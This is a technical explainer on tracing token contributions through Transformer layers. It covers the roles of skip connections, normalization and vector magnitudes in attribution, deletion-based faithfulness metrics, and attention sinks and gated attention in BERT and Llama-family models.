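# Skip connections and feature magnitudes in tracing information flow through Transformer layers

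## What a Transformer layer computes and what an attribution should say

A Transformer is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps one vector per token, called the hidden state, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Much of the research on this subject uses BERT-base, a 2018 Google model trained to fill in masked words, which has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. A token attribution gives each input token a number for how much it contributed to a particular output. For example, it can measure how much the word "dull" contributed to a classifier labeling a film review as negative.

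Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. It gives each position a set of weights that add up to 1, one for every position it reads from. These weights are easy to extract and draw as a map, and researchers have often used such maps as explanations. But an attention map only shows where a position reads from. A weight of 0.7 on a very short vector may add almost nothing, and the map has no entry for the skip connection, which carries each token's hidden state forward unchanged. Qiang, Pan and colleagues (2022) make both criticisms of attention-based methods in *AttCAT*.

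Measured by attention weights alone, 97.1% of what a position in BERT-base takes in at each layer comes from other positions, on average. When Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) also counted the skip connection, the normalization and the sizes of the vectors in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, the figure fell to 18.8%.

### One layer, step by step

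Let x₁, …, xₙ be the hidden states that enter a layer, each a row of d numbers. Attention runs in several heads in parallel. Within one head, learned matrices turn each hidden state into two shorter vectors, a query q and a key k, and the weight with which position i reads position j is

αᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ( qᵢ · kⱼ / √d′ )

where d′ is the length of the query and key vectors, usually 64. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, which makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1 over j.

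The head also computes the vectors that these weights multiply:

f(x) = (x Wᵥ + bᵥ) Wₒ

Here Wᵥ is the value matrix, bᵥ a bias vector and Wₒ the output matrix, which brings the result back to d numbers. This is the transformed vector, what the head would write for a token at full weight. It depends on the token being read and not on the position doing the reading. Adding up over heads h and positions j gives the output of attention at position i:

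ATTN(xᵢ) = Σₕ Σⱼ αʰᵢⱼ fʰ(xⱼ)

Implementations usually concatenate the heads before multiplying by the output matrix, which gives the same result as multiplying each head by its own part of the matrix and adding the products. Kobayashi and colleagues stress that attention can be written exactly as a sum over source positions.

Next comes the skip connection, which simply adds the original hidden state:

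yᵢ = xᵢ + ATTN(xᵢ)

Note that xᵢ joins the sum after the output matrix, with no attention weight and no matrix applied to it. (The layer equation that Qiang and colleagues print has xᵢ inside the bracket that Wₒ multiplies, which is not how the real layer works.)

A toy case with one head and hidden states of only two numbers makes this concrete. Token C reads tokens A, B and itself:

| Token read by C | Attention weight | Transformed vector |
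|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | f(A) = (0.2, 0) |
| B | 0.20 | f(B) = (3, 0) |
| C | 0.10 | f(C) = (0, 1) |

C's own hidden state is (0, 2), so attention plus the skip connection gives

0.70·(0.2, 0) + 0.20·(3, 0) + 0.10·(0, 1) + (0, 2) = (0.74, 2.10)

An attention map would show A as C's main source by a wide margin. But C enters the sum twice, through attention with a weight of 0.10 and through the skip connection, and the map includes only the attention weight.

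Two operations remain. Normalization rescales a vector y to a standard size:

LN(y) = γ ⊙ (y − m) / s + β

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the coordinates of y, γ is a learned gain for each coordinate, β is a learned bias, and ⊙ is coordinate-wise multiplication. Since s is computed from the whole sum, the layer's scaling of A's part depends on the contributions of B and C.

The feed-forward block then works on each position separately. In the original design it is

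FFN(u) = ReLU(u W₁ + b₁) W₂ + b₂

where u is the vector that enters the block, W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are learned, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. No information crosses between positions here. The trouble for anyone tracing tokens is the ReLU, because the ReLU of a sum is not in general the sum of the ReLUs, and u is already a mixture of several tokens. Like the attention block, the feed-forward block has its own skip connection and its own normalization.

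Current language models use the same overall design with different components. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes the version in the Llama models. These models use a simpler normalization, RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean, and they rotate queries and keys according to position. Their feed-forward block, SwiGLU, multiplies two transformed copies of its input together, with one acting as a gate on the other.

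### Where the normalization sits

Designers put the normalization in one of two places. The original Transformer and BERT apply it after each addition. Dropping the position index, and writing u for the vector between the two blocks and x′ for the layer's output:

u = LN( x + ATTN(x) ), then x′ = LN( u + FFN(u) )

The alternative is to normalize the input of each block and leave the skip path alone:

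u = x + ATTN( LN(x) ), then x′ = u + FFN( LN(u) )

Models of this kind have one extra normalization after the last layer, just before the prediction. Researchers call the two arrangements post-norm and pre-norm, and *Learning Deep Transformer Models for Machine Translation* (2019) already associated post-norm with "early versions" of the Transformer.

Model designers moved normalization ahead of each block to make Transformers easier to train, not to make them easier to interpret. Xiong, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture*, proved that normalizing after the addition (post-norm) produces large gradients near the output at the start of training, so the learning rate has to start very small and rise slowly, a schedule called warm-up. On a German-to-English translation task, their post-norm model scored around 34 BLEU (a measure of overlap with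 reference translations) with warm-up and 8.45 without it. Normalizing before each block removed the need for warm-up. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) leaves post-norm out of its analysis on the ground that modern Transformers have replaced it.

Where a model applies normalization determines what its skip connections carry. In a pre-norm model, the skip path doesn't pass through any normalization inside the stack, so the hidden state is the sum of the input embedding and everything the blocks have added so far. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing network, points out that this makes it straightforward to apply the final normalization and output matrix to an intermediate hidden state. A post-norm model rescales the sum twice in every layer, and a trace has to account for each rescaling.

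According to *Peri-LN* (2025), hidden states stay at a mostly constant scale under post-norm but can grow exponentially with depth under pre-norm. As the running total grows, a block output of a given length makes up a smaller share of it. A figure like the 18.8% above, which comes from a post-norm model, may therefore not hold for a current model and needs to be measured again there.

Other arrangements are also in use. The design that *Peri-LN* studies normalizes both the input and the output of each block. DeepNorm keeps the normalization after the addition but first multiplies the skip term by a constant c that depends on depth, giving LN( c·x + F(x) ), where F is either block. The skip connection therefore no longer has weight 1 in the sum. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) discusses DeepNorm as a way to stabilize very deep post-norm models, and the chess network uses it.

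### Composition, score and effect

"How much did token B contribute?" can mean several things, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

Attribution can mean describing what a hidden state consists of. The answer is then a set of vectors, one per source, that add up to the hidden state, as the four terms above add up to (0.74, 2.10). These vectors are the same whichever output one wants to explain. Within one attention block, finding them only requires keeping track of the terms in the sum. Across layers it is harder, because by layer 5 the hidden state at B's position is itself a mixture of many tokens, so a contribution from that position can't be credited to token B alone. The best-known way to combine layers is rollout, which multiplies together the token-to-token matrices of successive layers.

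The question can also be what makes up the target score, the single number being explained, such as the logit (the raw score before conversion to a probability) of one class or one next token. A language model computes a token's logit as the inner product of the final hidden state with a learned vector for that token, its unembedding vector. A contribution's effect on the score therefore depends on its direction as well as its size. A long contribution at right angles to the unembedding vector adds nothing to the score, and one that points against it lowers the score. In the toy case, if the output depended only on the first coordinate, C's own hidden state would contribute nothing to it directly, however long that vector was. Jantsch and colleagues add that an input embedding contributes directly only to the logit at its own position. Its effect on later positions passes through the layers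 in between.

Attribution in the strict sense belongs to this second kind of inquiry. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define it as the decomposition of a single prediction into contributions from each input feature. Many methods aim for completeness, meaning that the contributions add up to

f(x) − f(x′)

where f is now the model's score for a whole input (not the transformed vector), x is the actual input and x′ a reference input that stands for "nothing there". The reference can be all zeros, an average input or a sample from the data. For text, a row of mask or padding tokens will also do. None of these is the obviously right choice, and different choices can give different attributions for the same prediction.

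Finally, finding out what would change if B were a different token takes a second run of the network. The new token would have a different transformed vector and a different key. Because C's attention weights must sum to 1, the weights on A and on C itself would also shift. The s in the normalization would change too, and some of the ReLUs might switch on or off. A decomposition holds all of these fixed at their values from the original run.

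The two approaches can disagree even in tiny models. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, use one with four yes-or-no inputs:

score = 0.7·(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3·(x₃ or x₄)

With all four inputs present, the score is 1.0. Removing x₁ alone doesn't change it, because x₂ is enough by itself. Removing x₂ alone doesn't change it either, but removing both lowers it by 0.7. If each "or" becomes "and", removing either x₁ or x₂ alone lowers the score by 0.7, and the effects of the four single removals add up to 2.0, twice the score they are supposed to account for. A review that calls a film dull in two different sentences may well work like the "or" model. Sarpong and Commey say that confusing attribution with the effect of an intervention is a major source of misreading in high-stakes uses.

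### Faithfulness and the deletion test

An attribution is faithful to the extent that it matches what the model's output depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because a yes-or-no standard may be impossible for any method to meet.

The true attribution for a trained Transformer is unknown, so researchers mostly evaluate attributions with a deletion test. They rank the tokens by attribution score, remove or mask the top ones, run the model again and measure how much the prediction changes. A decomposition of the hidden state can be arithmetically exact and still do badly on this test, because it describes the hidden state for the original input, while the test measures the effect of changing that input.

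The older of the two usual measures, AOPC, comes from image recognition. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) overwrote small squares of an image with random values, most relevant square first, and averaged the fall in the classifier's output over up to 100 such steps and over all the images. If one plots the output against the number of squares gone, a good ranking makes the curve drop early and leaves a large area above it, hence "area over the perturbation curve". Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, give a version for text:

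AOPC(k) = (1/N) Σᵢ [ p(ŷ | xᵢ) − p(ŷ | x̃ᵢ) ]

There are N test texts; xᵢ is now a whole text, x̃ᵢ is the same text without its top-scored k% of words, and p(ŷ | ·) is the probability of the label ŷ that the model predicted for the intact text. A higher AOPC is better. At a single k, it is one point on the curve rather than an area. Qiang and colleagues average over k from 0 to 100% in steps of ten, while *Explaining Neural Network Predictions on Sentence Pairs via Learning Word-Group Masks* (2021) averages over removing the top one to ten words, so "AOPC" can refer to different quantities in different papers.

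The other measure is log-odds. Qiang and colleagues compute it by replacing the top words with padding tokens instead of deleting them:

Log-odds(k) = (1/N) Σᵢ log [ p(ŷ | x̃ᵢ) / p(ŷ | xᵢ) ]

A lower (more negative) log-odds score is better. The name "log-odds" is misleading because the score is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, not of odds. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.45, AOPC is 0.45 and this "log-odds" score is −0.69, whereas the true log-odds would change by −2.40. If the probability falls to 0.009, AOPC roughly doubles to 0.89, but the log score drops to −4.61. AOPC cannot exceed 1 for any text, but the log score has no lower bound, so a few texts whose predicted probability falls close to zero can dominate its average.

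Perhaps that is why AOPC and log-odds do not always rank methods the same way. When Chen and colleagues explained BERT's predictions on SST, a benchmark of sentences from film reviews, leaving out one word at a time scored better on AOPC than L-Shapley, which averages a word's effect over combinations of its neighbours (0.464 against 0.435). L-Shapley scored better on log-odds, where lower is better (−0.809 against −0.723).

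The ranking of attribution methods also depends on how words are removed. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022) reports AOPC on the same kind of sentences, with 10% of words removed by either padding or deletion. With padding, leave-one-out scored 34.8 percentage points, LIME (which fits a simple linear model to altered copies of the text) scored 32.8, and L-Shapley scored 31.9. Deletion reversed the order, with L-Shapley at 38.8, LIME at 36.6 and leave-one-out at 34.6.

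Comparing AOPC between models is even riskier. Edin and colleagues take two linear models with four inputs, where the correct attribution is known exactly. The first has weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has 0.0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Averaged over all four removals, the perfect ranking has an AOPC of 0.75 on the first model and 0.90 on the second, only because the second relies on fewer inputs. For real text classifiers on one dataset, they found that the best attainable AOPC averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. Some researchers compute the drop on logits instead of probabilities, in which case, as *Sea-Net* (2026) notes, the result has no fixed scale.

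## Measuring attention by the size of the vectors it moves

The smallest correction to an attention map is to include the vectors that its weights multiply, which requires only the attention block. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) made this correction in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, a year before they added the skip connection and the normalization.

### From weights to lengths

Implementations usually compute a head's output by forming a value vector for each token, adding these up with the attention weights, and multiplying the total by the output matrix:

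output at i = ( Σⱼ αᵢⱼ (xⱼWᵥ + bᵥ) ) Wₒ

Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding. The weight αᵢⱼ is a plain number, so it stays in front of its own term:

output at i = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ (xⱼWᵥ + bᵥ) Wₒ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

Since attention weights are positive, the length of the vector that token j adds is

‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖ = αᵢⱼ ‖f(xⱼ)‖

Kobayashi and colleagues score token j by this length instead of by its weight, and call the method norm-based analysis. If all transformed vectors had the same length, the two scores would agree.

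Here is the toy case from before, in which token C reads A, B and itself:

| Token read by C | Weight | Length of f | Weight × length | Share by weight | Share by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 70% | 17% |
| B | 0.20 | 3 | 0.60 | 20% | 71% |
| C | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 | 10% | 12% |

B supplies most of what attention adds at C's position, even though C's attention weight on B is less than a third of its weight on A.

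A token's score for a whole layer is the length of the sum of its vectors over all heads, ‖Σₕ αʰᵢⱼ fʰ(xⱼ)‖. If two heads produce opposite vectors for the same token, those vectors cancel in the sum, as they should. The score doesn't account for cancellation between different tokens, so two tokens whose long vectors cancel each other when added together will both score high.

The bias bᵥ causes a smaller problem. Because the weights sum to 1, attention adds the constant bᵥWₒ at every position, whichever tokens it attends to. The formula divides this constant among the tokens in proportion to their weights, so each token's length partly reflects the bias rather than the token.

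### What the lengths change in BERT

Kobayashi and colleagues ran BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia sequences of two consecutive paragraphs, averaging 122 tokens, and recorded the attention weights and vector lengths in all 144 heads. They first checked whether the lengths of the transformed vectors vary enough to matter. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) averaged 0.22 across heads, so a typical vector is between 0.78 and 1.22 times the average length for its head.

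That spread is too small to make a vector with a weight of 0.20 contribute more than one with a weight of 0.70. But the average obscures large differences within individual heads. In the most variable head, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest, and even in the least variable head it was more than four times as long.

The largest corrections are to the tokens that stand out most in attention maps. BERT's input has a classification token at the start and a separator token after each paragraph. Clark and colleagues (2019) found that many heads place very large weights on the separators, but that changing those weights hardly affected BERT's predictions. They guessed that a head puts its weight on the separator as a "no-op" when it has nothing to add. The weights can't confirm this guess, because a head that was collecting a lot from the separator could also give it a large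 weight.

When Kobayashi and colleagues multiplied each attention weight by the length of its transformed vector, separators, classification tokens, commas and periods generally contributed little. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, so those with greater weights tended to have shorter vectors. It was −0.34 for the classification token and −0.25 for commas and periods. For all other tokens it was −0.06, so their weights are almost no help in predicting the lengths of their vectors.

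BERT also discounts common words by giving them shorter transformed vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues ranked words by frequency in BERT's training data, with rank 1 for the most frequent, and averaged weights and lengths over all heads. Rank correlated at 0.75 with length and at only 0.06 with weight. Special tokens and punctuation account for a small part of this contrast, since the correlations without them are 0.69 and 0.28. An attention map shows only the weights, so it mostly leaves out this effect.

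### Two checks against known answers

These results describe what attention adds to a hidden state, but they don't show that vector lengths identify the right tokens. Testing that requires cases where the right tokens are known in advance.

Translation lets us compare both measures with human judgments. In a German-to-English Transformer, some attention heads attend to the German sentence while the model generates the English one, and human annotators can mark which German and English words correspond. For each English word, Kobayashi and colleagues took the German word with the largest attention weight or the largest weighted vector length, and compared the resulting pairs with the human ones. They paired the German word first with the English word the model had just received as input, then with the one it was about to generate, because it could match either. For example, when the model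 has just received "a" and is about to generate "student", the German word could correspond to "a" or "student".

| Alignment error rate (lower is better) | By weight | By length |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the word being written, mean of layers | 68.4 | 62.9 |
| Matched to the word being written, best layer | 47.7 | 41.4 |
| Matched to the word just read, mean of layers | 68.5 | 60.4 |
| Matched to the word just read, best layer | 29.8 | 25.0 |

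Vector lengths do better than attention weights in every row. The figures are averages over five training runs. The best-layer score by weight (29.8) had a standard deviation of 3.7 between runs, so the gap in the last row is not large compared with the noise. The gap in the third row is less likely to be due to noise. For comparison, fast_align and GIZA++, two programs built specifically for word alignment, scored 28.4 and 21.0.

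Finding the "best layer" requires the human answers. When matching to the word just read, one can instead choose the layer with the largest average lengths, which also gave 25.0. The same rule did badly when matching to the word being written, where it gave 83.0. The test measures agreement with people about which words correspond, which is not quite the same as finding the words that the model's output depends on.

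Grammar gives a somewhat closer check. In "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", only "pictures" determines whether the missing word is "do" or "does". *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) tested BERT on several thousand such sentences. BERT chose the correct form 96% of the time, so information about the noun's number must be reaching the blank. Attention weights highlighted the decisive word less well than random scores did. Multiplying the weights by the lengths of the vectors clearly improved the result. However, neither score includes the skip connection or the feed-forward block, which also shape the hidden state at the blank.

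### The dispute over attention as explanation

These findings bear on an argument that began before norm-based analysis existed. According to *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, Jain and Wallace, in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), and others found that removing or altering a model's attention weights can leave its performance unchanged and sometimes improve it. If very different weights lead to the same prediction, it's hard to see how the original weights explain it. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that same year in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation and how the test is run, and the question was still open in 2023.

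Vector lengths partly explain why a prediction can survive a change in attention weights. Changing the weight on a short vector barely changes the head's output, though moving that weight onto a long vector can change it much more. But lengths don't settle the dispute in favor of attention. They better describe what one attention block adds, but the rest of the network may not use it.

### Attention sinks and massive activations

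Current language models show a more extreme form of the mismatch seen with BERT's separators. An attention sink is a token, nearly always the first in the text, that draws a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 0.3 of the attention weight, averaged over the positions of a 64-token text. By this standard, 99% of heads in Llama 3 8B had a sink, compared with 92% in Llama 2 7B and 77% in GPT-2 XL. Llama 3 8B still had sinks in 91% of its heads when given random tokens instead of real text.

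Sink tokens usually also have a few very large coordinates in their hidden states, often thousands of times larger than usual, which researchers call massive activations. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced how attention sinks and massive activations arise in Llama and Qwen models.

It begins with a peculiarity of position. In a language model that writes from left to right, each token can read only itself and earlier tokens, so the first token reads only itself, with a weight of exactly 1. Its attention output is then a fixed linear function of its own hidden state, the same in every text. In Llama 2 7B this turns the first token's hidden state toward one particular direction, s, to which the feed-forward block of the second layer responds very strongly. That block multiplies two transformed copies of its input together, and for a few output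 coordinates k the result is approximately

FFN(h)ₖ ≈ λₖ (s · h)² = λₖ d cos²θ

where h is the normalized hidden state with d coordinates, θ is the angle between h and s, and λₖ is very large. (The last expression that Sun and colleagues print is λ√d cos θ, which has lost a square.) Most tokens are nearly at right angles to s and get almost nothing. The first token gets huge values, always in the same coordinates and in nearly the same proportions.

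Which token comes first hardly matters. When Sun and colleagues put each token in Llama 2 7B's vocabulary in first position, 99.65% developed massive activations. Periods and line breaks can also develop them later in a text, because in the early layers they attend mostly to themselves, much as the first token does.

The skip connection then carries the enormous values forward unchanged. Later blocks typically alter these coordinates by amounts a hundred to a thousand times smaller than the values themselves, until the feed-forward block of the second-to-last layer cancels them by writing nearly the same values with the opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise found that massive activations appear within one layer instead of building up over many.

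Two tokens with such hidden states become almost identical when the next attention block normalizes them. For example, suppose their hidden states are (1000, −2, 0.5, 1) and (1000, 3, −1, 0.5). RMSNorm divides each by the root mean square of its coordinates, about 500 for both, and returns roughly (2, −0.004, 0.001, 0.002) and (2, 0.006, −0.002, 0.001). Their keys will therefore be almost the same, in this text and in any other, and a head can learn queries that point toward that constant key. Gu and colleagues confirmed in Llama 3 8B that the direction of the key draws the attention. The first token's key is shorter than those of other tokens, but it lies at a small angle to their queries.

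### A huge hidden state and a short transformed vector

A token with a very large hidden state can add only a small vector to the tokens that attend to it. In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that from about the second layer onward, the first token's hidden state was far longer than the average of the others, while its value vectors were far shorter. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, which they call a value-state drain. They measured the vector after both the value and the output matrix, which is the transformed vector f(x) used in norm-based analysis.

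In a pre-norm model, the length of a hidden state x doesn't affect the length of f(x), because the value matrix multiplies the normalized hidden state. RMSNorm gives every hidden state the same length, √d, before applying the learned gain. The length of f(x) therefore depends only on the direction of x and on what the matrices do to that direction. For the sink's direction, they produce a short vector.

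Training seems to make the first token's transformed vector short because the softmax forces every head to put its weight somewhere. Guo and colleagues studied this in a one-layer Transformer trained on a toy task. The model usually predicts the next character from the current one, but after any of three trigger characters it must copy the character before the trigger. The single attention head is needed only for copying. It reads that earlier character after a trigger and otherwise puts most of its weight on the first token, whose transformed vector is the shortest of all.

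They proved that each half of the pattern strengthens the other in a simplified version of this model. If the first token's transformed vector is small and constant, its attention score grows as ½ log t over training time t. If its attention score is large and constant, its transformed vector shrinks toward one with the same number in every coordinate, which raises all the output logits equally without changing any probability. Replacing the softmax with ReLU, which lets a head give no weight to anything, removed both effects in the toy model.

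Some attention heads are idle only on certain kinds of text. Guo and colleagues identified one in Llama 2 7B that is idle on Wikipedia text, where its attention goes to the first token, but active on computer code from GitHub. The average attention map of such a head depends heavily on which texts are in the sample.

Gu and colleagues tested the role of value-vector length more directly, in models of about 60 million parameters. To each head they added a learned key that belonged to no token and fixed its value vector at zero. The sink moved to this key in 73% of heads, and no head had one on the first token. They then trained more models in which the key had a longer value vector. For one choice of the vector's direction, 44% of heads still used the key as a sink at length 5. At length 20 only 1.5% did, and 26% went back to the first token. Prediction error barely changed across the models.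 This is better evidence than a correlation, since it shows that forcing a position's value vector to be long stops the position from serving as a sink.

So it matters a great deal which magnitude one measures. Suppose a head gives the first token a weight of 0.80 and four other tokens 0.05 each. The first token's hidden state has length 1,000 and its transformed vector 0.1; for the other tokens the lengths are 10 and 2. (The numbers are invented, but the pattern is the usual one.)

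| Score | First token's share |
|---|---|
| Attention weight | 80% |
| Weight × length of hidden state | 99.8% |
| Weight × length of transformed vector | 17% |

Multiplying attention weights by the length of the hidden state makes the attention map worse. That length matters in the skip connection at the first token's position, where it is much larger than anything attention adds, but this applies only to that position, not to the tokens that attend to it.

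Even the correct length doesn't show a token's full effect on the head's output. If the first token were removed in this example, the softmax would spread its weight over the other four, raising each of their weights from 0.05 to 0.25 and making their contribution five times as large. The first token supplied little of the output but kept it small, and no decomposition of the sum can show that. When Gu and colleagues removed learned sinks from models trained with them, performance dropped significantly.

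*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) found a similar pattern in the gradients. During training, the gradient at the first token is far larger than at later ones, and most of the excess passes through the first token's value vector. This makes sense because many positions give that vector a large attention weight, so a small change to it would affect all of them.

*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes sinks with small value vectors from those with large ones, which can dominate a head's output at many positions. For models that process images as well as text, *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that the sink carries global information that shapes what the model writes. One therefore has to measure the vector's size in the model and head being studied, rather than assume that whatever looks like a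 sink contributes little.

### Gated attention

If sinks exist because a head can't turn itself off, letting it do so should remove them. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiplied each head's output by a gate before applying the output matrix. The model computes the gate's values, which lie between 0 and 1, from the attending token's hidden state. In a 15-billion-parameter model, the average attention weight on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the largest activation, averaged over layers, fell from 1,053 to 94. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved from 6.03 to 5.76.

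Moving the gate to the value vectors, so that it depended on the token being read, reduced the largest activation to 125 but left 29.7% of attention on the first token. Massive activations are therefore not necessary for an attention sink.

Sun and colleagues reached the same conclusion with 7-billion-parameter models that they trained from scratch, changing one thing at a time:

| Model | Heads with a sink | Largest activation | Perplexity |
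|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| One gate per head, computed from the hidden state | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| One gate per coordinate, computed from the hidden state | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
| One gate per coordinate, the same for every input | 42.2% | 1,922 | 10.1 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 44.7% | 520 | 9.8 |
| Training loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |

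(The 46.0% here and the 46.7% of Qiu and colleagues look alike by accident. The first is a share of heads and the second an average attention weight.)

The last two rows show that either effect can be mostly removed without removing the other. Extra normalization removes most of the massive activations and leaves the sinks, while training only on predictions with a long context removes most of the sinks and makes the activations ten times larger. A gate removes both, but only if it can respond to the input. This fits the idea that a sink works as an improvised switch, which becomes unnecessary when the model has such a gate.

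Another option is to drop the requirement that attention weights sum to 1. Gu and colleagues did this by replacing the softmax with a sigmoid. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to about 2%, and prediction error rose slightly.

Gating removes the worst mismatch between weights and lengths, but it also changes the sum that norm-based analysis starts from. With gᵢ for the gate at the reading position and vⱼ for the value vector of token j, a head's output is

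( gᵢ ⊙ Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ ) Wₒ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ (gᵢ ⊙ vⱼ) Wₒ

This is still an exact sum over source tokens. But the vector multiplied by each weight now depends on both the attending token and the source token, so one can't compute f(x) once per token and reuse it for every attending token. With a single gate value per head, gᵢ is a number and the effective weight is gᵢαᵢⱼ. In the per-head version that Qiu and colleagues trained, the gate averaged 0.17, so a row of effective weights adds up to about 0.17 on average instead of 1. An attention map of such a model drawn from the softmax weights alone would leave out this scaling, so a head with a gate near 0 would look the same as one with a gate of 1.

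## Adding the skip connection and the normalization

Measuring attention by vector length still leaves out the longest vector in the toy sum, C's own hidden state (0, 2), which arrives through the skip connection. Write aᵢⱼ for everything that token j adds at position i through attention, summed over heads:

aᵢⱼ = Σₕ αʰᵢⱼ fʰ(xⱼ)

After the skip connection, the sum at position i is

yᵢ = Σⱼ≠ᵢ aᵢⱼ + (aᵢᵢ + xᵢ)

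The term in brackets includes both routes by which a token contributes to its own position. The two vectors can partly cancel, so one should add them before measuring the length of the result. For C, they point in the same direction, and their sum is (0, 0.10) + (0, 2) = (0, 2.10).

Abnar and Zuidema used a simpler correction in their 2020 version of rollout. They assumed that attention and the skip connection always contribute equally, so they halved every attention weight and added 0.5 to the token's weight for itself. For C, this gives 35% to A, 10% to B and 55% to C. The measured lengths are 0.14 for A, 0.60 for B and 2.10 for C, or 5%, 21% and 74%. Equal mixing underestimates C's own share here, and it still ranks A above B because it relies on attention weights.

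### Splitting the normalization

In a post-norm model such as BERT, the sum then goes through a normalization. Subtracting the mean works term by term, since the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. So does multiplying by the gain γ, which scales each coordinate by a constant. Only dividing by the standard deviation s does not, because the standard deviation of a sum is not the sum of the standard deviations.

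Kobayashi and colleagues get around this by computing s once, from the whole sum y, and dividing every term by that same number:

LN(y) = Σⱼ g(yⱼ) + β, where g(v) = γ ⊙ (v − m(v)) / s(y)

This identity is exact for the input the model processed. The bias β does not belong to any token and is left out of the comparison.

The toy example needs RMSNorm because it doesn't subtract the mean. With only two coordinates, subtracting the mean would put every vector on the same line. The root mean square of (0.74, 2.10) is 1.57. Suppose the learned gains are 2 for the first coordinate and 0.5 for the second. After dividing by 1.57 and multiplying by the gains, A's vector becomes (0.18, 0), B's becomes (0.76, 0) and C's becomes (0, 0.67).

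| Token | Equal mixing | Measured lengths | Lengths after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | 5% | 11% |
| B | 10% | 21% | 47% |
| C | 55% | 74% | 42% |

The gain moves B ahead of C by enlarging the coordinate that A and B write to and shrinking the one that holds C's own state. Dividing by 1.57 doesn't change the percentages, because it shrinks all three vectors by the same factor. With ordinary layer normalization, subtracting the mean can also change the percentages, because it removes more from some vectors than from others.

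The fixed denominator causes errors when one uses the decomposition to predict the output without some term. Without B's vector, the decomposition predicts an output of (0.18, 0.67). The real output would be slightly different, (0.19, 0.71), because the root mean square falls to 1.49 and everything that remains gets about 6% longer. Without C's skip term, the root mean square would fall to 0.53, and the output would be (2.80, 0.09) instead of the predicted (0.94, 0.03). The error grows with the size of the missing term, and the skip term is usually the largest. Both calculations also keep the attention weights unchanged.

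Pre-norm models, which normalize before each block, need a different calculation. The attention terms become aᵢⱼ = Σₕ αʰᵢⱼ fʰ(LN(xⱼ)), and xᵢ is added to them unnormalized. The denominator for token j depends only on xⱼ, so analyzing a single block doesn't require holding it fixed. In later layers, however, xⱼ is already a mixture of several source tokens, and splitting LN(xⱼ) among them again requires fixing its denominator at the observed value. The extra normalization just before the prediction must be handled the same way.

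### Mixing ratios in BERT and RoBERTa

The mixing ratio summarizes how much of a block's output comes from other positions. Kobayashi and colleagues define it as

rᵢ = ‖Σⱼ≠ᵢ g(aᵢⱼ)‖ / ( ‖Σⱼ≠ᵢ g(aᵢⱼ)‖ + ‖g(aᵢᵢ + xᵢ)‖ )

The vectors from other tokens are summed before the length is measured, so two vectors that cancel each other contribute nothing to the length. In the toy case, the ratio is 26% before normalization and 58% after.

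They measured the ratio in 32 masked language models: several sizes of BERT, 25 copies of BERT-base trained from different random seeds, and two sizes of RoBERTa, a later model of the same type. The table gives averages over all tokens and layers on the Wikipedia texts, with the lowest and highest single values in brackets.

| What the measure includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% (45.0–100) | 95.8% (3.8–100) |
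| Lengths of the attention vectors | 85.2% (4.9–100) | 84.4% (13.8–100) |
| Attention weights, equal mixing with the skip | 48.6% (22.5–50.0) | 47.9% (1.9–50.0) |
| Lengths, with the measured skip | 22.3% (2.0–65.7) | 19.6% (1.8–69.9) |
| Lengths, with skip and normalization | 18.8% (1.3–61.3) | 16.2% (1.5–73.4) |

Adding the measured skip term makes by far the largest change, lowering BERT-base from 85.2% to 22.3%. Adding the normalization lowers it by another 3.5 points, but makes almost no difference in RoBERTa-large (19.8% before and 19.7% after).

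The equal-mixing row is the first row divided by two rather than a real measurement, so it is near 50% for any model whose positions put little attention on themselves. Equal mixing overstates the typical amount of mixing. It also can't go above 50%, even though some tokens in BERT-base take more than half of their output from other positions.

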